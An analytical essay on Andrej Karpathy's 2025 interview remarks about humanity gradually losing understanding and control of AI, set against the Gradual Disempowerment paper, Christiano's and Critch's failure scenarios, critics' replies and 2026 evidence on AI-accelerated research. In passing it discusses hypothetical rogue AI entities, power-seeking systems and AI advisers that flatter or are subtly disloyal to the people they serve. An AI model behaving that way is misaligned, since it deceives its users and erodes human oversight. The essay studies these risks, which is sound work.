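# Andrej Karpathy on AI Risk as a Gradual Loss of Human Understanding and Control

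## What did Karpathy say, and what did he mean?

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher and teacher who was a founding member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He later became Director of AI at Tesla, where, according to his website, he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In October 2025 he was running Eureka Labs, an education company he founded in 2024.

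On 17 October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation with Karpathy of nearly two and a half hours, with a transcript, under the title *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as he remembers people using it in OpenAI's early days, to mean a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Much of the conversation was about why he thought such a system was still some way off and how he would like to teach people. For a little under four minutes, starting at 01:17:36, they discussed what the world might look like once AI exceeds human ability. Karpathy said the most likely outcome was that people would gradually lose their understanding of what is going on around them, and their control over it.

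Karpathy had in mind a future in which humans gradually lose understanding and control amid many AI systems at odds with one another. This differs from the best-known picture of AI danger, a takeover in which one AI system or a coordinated group of them seizes power from humans.

### The terms

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. But Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern you might hire, and by that higher standard he didn't think anyone had built one. He used Claude and Codex, the coding systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, every day and found them impressive. But he said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't properly operate a computer, and didn't remember what you told them. He guessed that fixing these problems would take about ten years.

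The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in his post *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he preferred a different definition. He had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" only the day before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wondered in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* whether a system would have to be more or less an AGI before Karpathy would count it as an agent. The difference matters for the remark about risk, because by "autonomous entities" Karpathy meant things more capable than anything on sale in 2025.

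Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of understanding means fewer and fewer people can explain what the systems around them do and why. Loss of control means people can no longer steer or correct outcomes, and it can happen to a society while individuals still control their own systems. Karpathy defined neither kind of loss when he brought them up, but he drew the distinctions in response to Patel's questions.

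### The exchange

Patel began by asking whether superintelligence would feel different in kind from ordinary people or companies. Karpathy said he saw it as "a progression of automation in society". In his view, computers have taken over one task after another, and more autonomous systems will take over much of the digital work and later the physical work. Superintelligence would continue that trend. Patel objected that automation covers what humans can already do, whereas superintelligence implies doing things they can't. Karpathy answered that people invent new things, so inventing new things is one more job to automate.

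This is an odd answer, and Mowshowitz criticized it. He argued that a superintelligence might invent things that are in practice beyond human reach, so labelling all invention "automation" hides what Patel was asking about. That seems right as a criticism of the word, but it weakens Karpathy's forecast less, because he conceded most of the point a moment later. Patel asked whether a civilization of AIs would feel different if they thought very fast, ran in huge numbers of copies and could merge the copies back together. Karpathy said yes, it would be "extremely foreign", though still automation underneath.

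Patel had asked only what such a world would feel like, and Karpathy brought up risk unprompted. He said he starts to get nervous about "this gradual loss of control and understanding of what's happening". In the rough order he gave, people will "gradually layer all this stuff everywhere", fewer and fewer of them will understand it, and they will lose control too. He said "most likely outcome" twice within a few sentences, once about the loss of understanding alone and once about both losses together.

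Patel doubted that losing understanding and losing control go together. His first example was the board of a chipmaker such as TSMC or Intel, whose members he pictured as prestigious 80-year-olds with very little understanding of the business. He then noticed that they might not have much control either, so he switched to the President of the United States, who has a great deal of power but far less understanding. Karpathy conceded the point, called it good pushback, and said he expected people to lose both.

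Karpathy could have given a better reply. A president can govern without understanding most of what the government does because other people understand it, and the president can question or fire them. Karpathy had just predicted a shortage of such people. If nobody in an organization can explain the system, nobody can carry out the leader's orders intelligently. But he didn't say this, and Patel's objection to what he did say holds, because a ruler's ignorance does not by itself show that the ruler has lost control.

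Patel thought the loss of understanding was obvious, but asked why there would also be a loss of control. Karpathy first warned that he didn't know what things would look like at that point. He then said that if he "were to write sci-fi novels", they would have several competing entities that slowly grow more autonomous, rather than a single entity that takes over everything. In these novels, some of the entities "go rogue and the others fight them off". He called the result a "hot pot of completely autonomous activity that we've delegated to", and said he felt it would have that flavor.

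Patel turned the sketch into a theory, suggesting that people lose control because of what emerges from competition among the AIs, not because the AIs are smarter than people. Karpathy never agreed with this theory, though later readers may well credit him with it. He said instead that many of these systems will be tools acting on behalf of people, so "maybe those people are in control", yet society as a whole may have lost control over whether it gets the outcomes it wants.

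A traffic jam works this way. Every driver has full command of a car, and none of them chose the jam.

Karpathy moved between AI as a tool and AI gone rogue in under a minute, but the two ideas don't fit together very well. When a system goes rogue, both its owner and society lose control of it. Society could also lose control while everyone's tools do just what their owners ask, and better engineering of each tool would not obviously solve that problem. Karpathy may have meant that both will happen. Patel didn't ask, and at 01:21:30 he changed the subject to whether AI would speed up its own development.

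### How much of it is a forecast?

Karpathy predicted that AI systems will spread into everything, that fewer people will understand them, and that people will lose control along with understanding. The competing entities, the rogues and the fighting belong to the novel, which he labeled as fiction. But they are also his only explanation for the loss of control, so the more alarming half of his prediction rests on the fictional part. He also suggested that individuals might stay in charge while society does not, but he qualified each half of that idea with "maybe".

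He gave no probability. "Most likely" means only that he thinks this outcome is more likely than any other, and with enough alternatives its probability could be well below 50%. He also gave no date for the loss. The decade in the title is his estimate of how long it will take to get AI that works like an employee, and he didn't say how long after that the loss would happen. Extinction did not come up in the exchange. His remark about the single entity doesn't rule out a takeover, because he said what his own novel would be about but didn't argue that the other novel couldn't come true.

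Karpathy also said little about the mechanism. He didn't try to explain what the entities would compete for, why their owners couldn't switch them off, or why people would lose control even if some of the entities kept fighting off the rogue ones. An answer to any of these questions would turn his sketch into an argument that someone could test.

Mowshowitz thought the scenario plausible. He was also struck that Karpathy called human loss of control the most likely future but named no way of preventing it. "Missing mood?" Mowshowitz wrote, meaning that Karpathy's tone did not suit the content.

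About half an hour later, while discussing whether the industry was building too many data centers, Karpathy told Patel that he knew he sounded pessimistic but was in fact optimistic. He meant that he thought the technology would work. This is consistent with his concern about losing understanding and control, because he expects that loss to come from AI that succeeds.

### Education as the remedy

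In the last part of the interview, from 01:56:20, Karpathy came closest to saying what might prevent this loss of control. Patel asked why he was building a school instead of doing AI research. Karpathy said that the big labs' work felt somewhat predetermined to him, and that he could help there but wouldn't make much difference of his own. His big fear was that AI development would happen off to one side of humanity, and "that humanity gets disempowered by it". He cared about more than the Dyson spheres (imagined structures around a star that collect its energy) that AI might one day build by itself. He dreaded a future like *WALL-E*, the animated film in which people lie in floating chairs while machines do everything for them, or *Idiocracy*, a comedy about a population that has become too stupid to run its own society.

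Both films are about people whose abilities have declined, and neither has competing AIs that fight off rogues. "Disempowered" therefore covers the possible loss of the abilities that made people worth consulting, as well as the loss of control over events that he had described forty minutes earlier. Education plainly addresses the loss of abilities. It also has some bearing on the loss of control, which by Karpathy's account starts when too few people understand the systems.

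His plan was an elite technical school, which he compared to Starfleet Academy, the training college for spaceship crews in *Star Trek*. He wanted a physical campus and, as a tier below it, a digital version open to all eight billion people. He wanted the teaching to work like the one-to-one Korean lessons he had once taken. His tutor could tell from a short conversation what he knew, and she then gave him material at the right level, so that only his own memory limited him. He said that no AI came close to this and that it was too early to try to build one that did. In the meantime, he was making a more conventional course on AI. The full version of his remedy therefore depends on better AI, which also brings on the problem.

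Karpathy also said that education is useful before AGI and will be fun after it. People still go to the gym even though machines do the heavy lifting, and he thinks they will study in the same spirit. Patel noticed that this seemed inconsistent, since Karpathy had just described the school as a way of keeping humanity in control and was now describing it as a pastime.

Karpathy answered at 02:09:41, "I do think eventually it's a bit of a losing game." He placed the loss in the long term, further out than most people in the industry think about. Until then, he said, people could go much further than they do now, and anyone might speak five languages or know the whole basic undergraduate curriculum. Patel pressed him again, saying that in such a world nobody changes the course of technology by their own work or thinking, even if an AI politely asks for their approval. "Maybe," Karpathy said.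 He thought people who understand a lot could stay in the loop and move things forward during a transitional period, but that in the long run this "probably goes away" and knowing things might become a sport, like powerlifting.

This large concession makes Karpathy's position more coherent. In his view, education gives people influence for a while and a good life afterwards. He offered some evidence, or at least examples, for the good life, saying that aristocrats and the ancient Greeks had others to do their work and that many of them spent their time improving body and mind. He does not claim that an educated population would keep control permanently. Mowshowitz thought Karpathy was right to worry about disempowerment but was looking for the solution in the wrong place, since education was very unlikely to turn a loss into a win. Karpathy had already agreed with him about the long term.

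He has since left the school. Seven months after the interview, he joined the Anthropic team that carries out the huge training runs behind its Claude models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

### How the remark changed in retelling

Most people who heard about the interview secondhand probably never learned of this part. Patel's summary at the top of the transcript lists Karpathy's views on training methods, economic growth, self-driving cars and education, but leaves out the loss of control. Four days later *Fortune* ran a story by Eva Roytburg (2025), *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, about how far off AGI was and how badly agents worked. She contrasted Karpathy's ten-year forecast for AGI with the much shorter ones from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and quoted the head of a prediction-markets company who thought the interview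 ought to burst the bubble if anything could. She did not mention Karpathy's remark about risk.

Roytburg's *Fortune* story did not mention that Karpathy also expected AI to slip out of society's control. The closest it came was Karpathy's warning about "mountains of slop accumulating across software", with more security breaches to follow, which is a danger from AI that works badly. A reader would have concluded that Karpathy thought AI was overrated, which in October 2025 he partly did.

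Karpathy used the phrase "God in a box" at 01:27:33, several minutes after the risk exchange had ended, while arguing with Patel over whether AI would make the economy grow faster. He was rejecting an assumption he thinks other people make, that one day a fully general intelligence will simply be there, ready to solve any problem. If the phrase is quoted next to his remark about losing control, it could be misread as referring to an all-powerful machine that he either feared or was ruling out. He did say that his novel would not be about a single entity that takes over, but he said so elsewhere, in different words, in answer to a different question.

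Even Mowshowitz's careful and nearly complete retelling made Karpathy's account neater than it was. In his version, the entities "initially" compete on behalf of people and then become more autonomous, so the tools come first and the rogues later. Karpathy had mentioned the tools last, as a qualification, and hadn't said that one stage leads to the other. Mowshowitz also left out the science-fiction novel, which makes a sketch read like a prediction. He accepted the resulting story and called it the baseline scenario, but he added a condition that Karpathy had not: the world gets that far only if people first solve, or luckily escape, several other problems that he considers close to impossible.

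## Is this the same as the gradual-disempowerment argument?

Karpathy gave almost no reason why people would lose control, but others had already published a detailed one. In January 2025, nine months before the interview, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over their civilization step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. No AI would have to seize power for this to happen. Karpathy's view overlaps with theirs, but two of his worries play little part in their argument, and they make many claims that he doesn't.

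### The argument

Companies and governments serve people reasonably well, and the usual explanation is that people can vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that these institutions depend on people to function. A company needs workers, a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. This dependence has always existed, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects people.

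David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's six authors, said "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. He said that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

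AI could end firms' and governments' need for people. At present, firms make what people will buy with their wages. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, people will earn less and firms will have less reason to care what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise have little to lose by ignoring its citizens. Rentier states, which are funded by oil or other natural wealth and can often give their people little say, are a partial precedent.

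The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them, so the ideas that lasted mostly kept people alive and working. If AI writes books, makes arguments and provides companionship, harmful ideas can spread without that limit. Tom Davidson, who rejects much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), calls this a great point.

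Voters might try to use one system to repair another, for example by supporting laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from replacing people have money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and each success brings them more. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the drift in each system to weaken the checks on the others.

All of this could happen while every AI does what its owner asks, because managers and ministers who insist on keeping people involved lose ground to competitors who don't. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls the loss "effectively irreversible". To reverse it, people would need money, votes or the threat of withholding their work, all of which they would have lost. The paper says this could end in extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes a large share of the world's resources and people might no longer be able to claim that share. It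 also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, had described something similar in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his first scenario, which he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at reaching measurable goals. But reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and whether people feel informed is easier to measure than whether they are informed. Society gets more and more of what it measures, drifts away from what people want, and slowly loses the ability to correct itself.

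In Christiano's second scenario, training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence, and eventually there is a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues cite his post as an argument that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but that fairly describes only the first scenario. Karpathy's rogue entities have more in common with the second.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch told several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, automated companies supply one another with materials, machines and power until together they need nothing from anyone else. More generally, Critch argued that some processes, such as wars and markets, carry on in much the same way whoever performs each part. If one company in the story became cautious, another would take over its business.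 These companies do their damage by trading successfully, whereas some of Karpathy's entities go rogue and have to be fought.

### Two firms and a human reviewer

An invented example shows how people can each keep control of their own AI and still lose control together. Two rival firms let AI make most of their decisions, and both employ people to review those decisions before they take effect. Review is slow and costs money, but it catches mistakes that would otherwise put customers off the whole industry. The invented numbers below give one firm's earnings.

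| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops review | 14 | 7 |

If the rival keeps its reviewers, the firm earns 10 by keeping its own and 14 by dropping them. If the rival drops its reviewers, the firm earns 4 by keeping its own and 7 by dropping them. The firm therefore drops its reviewers in either case, and so does the rival, which faces the same payoffs. Each earns 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their reviewers.

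Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has lost command of its AI, and neither manager has made a mistake.

An outside authority could help by fining firms that drop review. With a fine of 5, a firm that dropped review would earn 9 instead of 14 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 7 against a careless one, so it would earn more by keeping review in both cases. But the authority has to be willing and able to impose the fine, which is why the state's own drift matters so much to the larger argument.

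The example shows only that two firms make less money than they could. To conclude that humans will be disempowered, Kulveit and colleagues also have to claim that human involvement was what kept decisions tied to human interests, and that organizations throughout society face the same choice. They argue that firms with strict human oversight will lose out to firms without it. The strength of this competitive pressure is one of the main points their critics dispute.

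### How the two views compare

Karpathy did not mention the paper or its authors in the exchange with Patel, and he is not known to have cited it publicly. The word "disempowered" is common in writing about AI risk, so his use of it doesn't show that he had read the paper. Similar ideas had circulated since at least 2019, and he could have arrived at his view on his own.

Both accounts describe a slow process in which people hand over work because doing so is useful, and neither requires a single villain. Both also involve competition. In Karpathy's sketch, the AIs themselves compete. In the paper, competition is mostly between companies and states that people still nominally control, and it pushes those people out.

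Karpathy treats the loss of understanding as a worry in its own right. Kulveit and colleagues treat systems too complicated for people to follow as more of a symptom. They imagine politicians who ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. But their argument would still work if everyone understood what was happening, since both managers in the example could read the table and would drop review anyway.

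The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't depend on AI systems going rogue. Karpathy's picture suggests that things might be all right if the AIs defending against rogue ones won. In the paper's argument, people could defeat every rogue system and still lose their influence to the obedient systems that had replaced them at work.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a society that loses control might never get it back, which Karpathy did not say. He also didn't discuss taxes, voting or wages, so he never explained why institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed.

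This last difference matters for his remedy. Education makes people more capable, but if Duvenaud is right, they were protected by being needed. A well-educated population has no more bargaining power than an uneducated one if AI can do its work more cheaply. Karpathy partly concedes this when he says that learning may become a pastime.

### Wouldn't people's own AI warn them?

The most serious objection is that the people at risk would have AI too. If it is capable and does what they ask, they can ask it whether they are losing power and what to do about it. Christiano made a version of this objection in the discussion under Critch's post in 2021, when he asked where a fully automated firm that was faithful to its shareholders would ever use its resources against their interests. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates, which represent a person's interests, among their possible remedies.

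Davidson details the objection, starting with money. Even if no human earns a wage, people will still own the companies, the land and the data centers. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition among systems that are cheap to copy may push wages down to little more than running costs, and governments can tax whatever is left. The owners would then have most of the buying power and could decide what kind of culture was worth producing.

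Davidson then asks who at the top would lose control. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and a few dozen people run them. If their AI assistants were truthful, these people would learn that they were heading for disaster, and he finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI labs would all go along with it. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the two-firm example, a firm that breaks a truce gains 4 once, but if its rival retaliates, it loses 3 in every later round. After two such rounds, it is worse off than if it had kept the truce.

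He guesses that all humans losing power to AI that does what people want is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, so much of the work can wait.

Defenders of the gradual-disempowerment argument have several replies. One is that warning people about a problem doesn't mean they will agree on what to do about it. One of the paper's authors has said that the central question is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together, and that they are not certain of the answer. For example, if several states in an arms race each had a superb AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might become so good at threats and binding commitments that no settlement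 is possible.

The same author compared humans to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have honest human lawyers, but the monkeys contribute nothing to the city's economy, and the city keeps bidding for the land. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Another reply in the same debate was that owners may struggle to keep their share of a radically changing economy, because it is hard to hold a fund that tracks companies and kinds of property that don't exist yet.

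Another reply is about speed. One defender of the argument proposed a model in which two teams of people and AIs compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. The people in one team tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in the other ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. The defender predicts that the unrestricted team will win, but that its people will no longer be in charge. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. This is the right question, because a team can retaliate the following week only if it survives, and the threat of retaliation gives the teams a reason to cooperate.

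People may also ignore good advice. One participant in the debate pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and it isn't obvious that an AI economist would have changed his mind. Many people might prefer an AI that flatters them to one that tells them they are losing.

Davidson tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. He pictured about 20 leading AI companies whose customers increasingly choose systems that play down what is happening, while those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. But the AIs in his scenario are slightly disloyal, and he doubts that would last once millions of AIs were working to make AI more loyal.

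Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Defenders say the argument needs no misaligned AI if "aligned" means doing what the developer wants and approves of. They agree that the danger goes away if it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. But building an AI like that would already mean solving most of the problem, and it isn't clear that the leading companies are building one.

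The best objection to the paper is strong against the claim that everyone loses power, but much weaker if only most people do. Davidson finds the process much easier to believe when a few owners and officials stay in control while everyone else loses influence. That outcome fits Karpathy's remark about individuals who keep control while society loses it, so the objection applies less to Karpathy, who claimed less than the paper does.

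His worry about understanding is also relevant to the objection. Davidson's leaders stay safe because truthful advisers tell them what is going on. If nobody can check that advice any longer, the leaders will find it harder to tell a truthful adviser from a flattering one. The plan to wait and respond as problems appear has the same weakness, because people first have to recognize the problems.

### Wouldn't people fight back?

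In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people put up too little resistance in the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Every feedback loop in both scenarios makes things worse, he says. He thinks this treats technology as something that just happens to people, even though people have organized against past technologies, and laws and institutions have changed their course.

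He also points out that people respond to what they believe is happening. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. A widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could likewise lead to protest movements and new laws well before it was true. So a forecast of gradual disempowerment could help prevent it.

This is a fair criticism, though Jedlička somewhat overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organize, and answer that pressure from the other systems would probably wear them down. But they don't work out how opposition might change what happens. The criticism applies more strongly to Karpathy's sketch, because in it only the AIs fight.

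If the paper is right about why institutions listen to people, any resistance also has to come early, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička thinks major social conflict is likely. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI. This break could come before anyone has built such AI.

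## Why does he reject a sudden intelligence explosion, and is he right?

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to protest, pass laws or act on good advice. Karpathy expects AI to spread through society gradually. Many of the people most worried about AI instead expect "foom", a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by AI that does AI research.

### Where the idea of foom comes from

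The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

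Good didn't work out how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each step would take. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much an AI improves when it works on its own ability to think. If the returns on that work shrink quickly, progress stalls, but if they hold up, each gain makes a larger one possible. Yudkowsky argued, partly from the evolution of the human brain, that the returns could hold up through a long series of improvements.

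People who expect foom usually also expect a single system to take over, because foom would turn a small lead into a decisive one. When AI improves slowly, a company six months ahead of its rivals has a slightly better product. If its AI made ten years of progress in those six months, nobody else would have anything that could stop it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for the takeover view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, a month before Karpathy's interview.

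Some people expect rapid growth without a single winner. In 2011, Yudkowsky debated foom, a sudden intelligence explosion, with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson thought AI could make the economy grow enormously faster, but that many firms trading with one another would share the gains.

### Karpathy's case

Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy working in parallel would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but that it would be business as usual, because the explosion has been going on for decades. Engineers use search engines, code editors and now AI to build the next generation of tools. He counted all of this as recursive self-improvement and saw AI as a continuation of that process, with no sharp break.

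Karpathy's evidence was economic growth. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone didn't have an App Store, and phones gained their current abilities over so many years that their effect didn't stand out in the GDP curve. He expected the same of AI, with growth staying at about 2% a year.

He also argued from what he had learned about reliability at Tesla. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Karpathy said that every nine takes the same amount of work. Carnegie Mellon had a self-driving truck on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy took a ride in an early Waymo that seemed perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He then spent five years at Tesla, where the team got through two or three nines, and in 2025 he still didn't consider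 self-driving finished. He expects the same gap between demonstration and product in serious software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

### Patel's reply

Patel's main objection was that an AI able to replace workers adds to the labor force, whereas a phone only makes existing workers more productive. Billions of these AIs could start companies, invent things and find their own place in the economy, as skilled immigrants do. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by 10% or more a year for decades.

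Karpathy countered that computers were labor too, since they took over calculations that people used to do for a living, and growth didn't change. This is true, but those computers left people to do nearly everything else, whereas Patel was talking about an AI that would leave them no work to do.

Patel also said that growth has sped up before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% in the Industrial Revolution by his figures. An economy doubles in roughly 350 years at the old rate and 35 at the new one. Another tenfold increase would bring that below four years. Karpathy was suspicious of records from before the Industrial Revolution, and asked whether Patel was expecting another "magical" event. Patel said the important thing about the Industrial Revolution was that it hadn't been magical. Nobody looking closely at 1770 would have found one decisive invention, yet growth still became much faster.

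Karpathy said he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another" on whether AI differs from earlier technology. At the end of the exchange, he said he understood Patel's view but didn't feel it intuitively.

Mowshowitz was less patient and wanted Karpathy to choose between his claims that the curve would get "extremely vertical" and that growth would stay at 2%. Karpathy had also suggested that a sudden jump would need something like a new energy source. Mowshowitz replied that a superintelligence would disrupt the growth trend even if it did nothing except design a cheap fusion plant.

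They also disagree about how much of the economy is knowledge work. Karpathy guessed that work a person could do from home makes up 10 to 20% of the economy. Mowshowitz, after asking a chatbot for a breakdown, put knowledge work at about 75% of economic value. Neither estimate is reliable, but the gap matters because automating a tenth of the economy would be much harder to see in the statistics than automating most of it.

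A partial defense of Karpathy is that GDP counts things at the price people pay, so a service that AI makes almost free can transform daily life but barely add to GDP. But that also makes steady GDP growth poor evidence that nothing dramatic is happening to the technology.

### Does a smooth past mean a smooth future?

A simple equation shows the problem with reasoning from smooth curves. If capability I grows at the rate dI/dt = cI^k, the exponent k sets how much existing capability helps to produce more. If k is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. If k is 2, doubling capability quadruples the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In both cases, if capability starts at 1 and c is 0.02, it initially grows by 2% a year.

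| Year | Capability if k = 1 | Capability if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | unbounded |

After ten years, growth is 2% in the first case and 2.5% in the second. Growth in real economies varies by more than that difference from year to year, so nobody could tell from the early years which case they were in. Forty years later, the first economy has not quite tripled, while the second has grown too large to plot.

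This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody can measure capability on such a scale, and a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time experiments take, would slow any real system before its capability reached infinity. With k below 1, growth would slow even without these limits.

Karpathy could reply that he has much more than ten years of data. By his account, growth has been roughly constant for two or three centuries, and if k had been 2 all that time, the explosion would have ended long ago. That's a good reply, but it doesn't answer Patel's point about labor. New ideas had to come from people then, and the supply of people grew slowly however good their tools became. If AI can do the research itself, that limit disappears, and past growth is no longer a guide to k.

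### What has happened since the interview

AI progress has sped up. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. METR (2026) had found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026.

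Oddly, this fits Karpathy's march of nines. Suppose an AI has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. Adding a nine of reliability cuts that chance tenfold, which lets the AI finish tasks ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings. At the old pace that took nearly two years, much as a nine did at Tesla, and at the new pace it takes one year. Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and more AIs can do that work in less time.

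The time horizon measurement has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold steps. Models passed the easier range some time ago, so this difference doesn't explain the recent speed of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

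A more damaging objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. Karpathy had warned about this gap between demonstration and product, and these figures are the best recent evidence for his side.

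Other evidence goes against him. In October 2025 he told Patel that he couldn't find a sudden jump in any of the statistics. OpenAI has since published the error rates of 13 of its models at predicting the next piece of text in a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This doesn't prove that AI is speeding up AI research, because a company can also lower the error by spending more on training, but it does break a trend that had been smooth for more than three years.

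Anthropic looked for the cause directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully on its own. To produce these figures, one copy of Claude studied how staff carried out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and another rated how automated the tasks were.

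METR also spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, and the investigators were very uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw.

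The k = 2 column would show a doubling by year 25, but a one-time gain from a good new tool would look the same.

There are reasons to expect the gains to level off. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that by June 2026 Claude was producing code faster than Anthropic's staff could review it, so review had become the bottleneck. If AI makes 90% of a project instant and people still do the other 10% at the old speed, the whole project goes only ten times faster. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the models very different in kind.

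All of this evidence is about AI itself, but Karpathy's forecast of 2% growth was for the whole economy, where a speedup inside a few labs could take years to show.

### What the forecasters now expect

Patel had always expected AI to raise growth, but in 2026 he began to expect it sooner. Early in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

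Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, even though, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out, there was little evidence that it could ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel argued that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, but AI companies mostly want whatever trains a better model, and a machine can work through possible improvements and measure each one.

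A reader objected that choosing the right thing to measure is most of the job. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. I find this more plausible for text prediction than for judgment or taste, which nobody knows how to score. Patel granted that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything, and complained that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem couldn't edit his videos.

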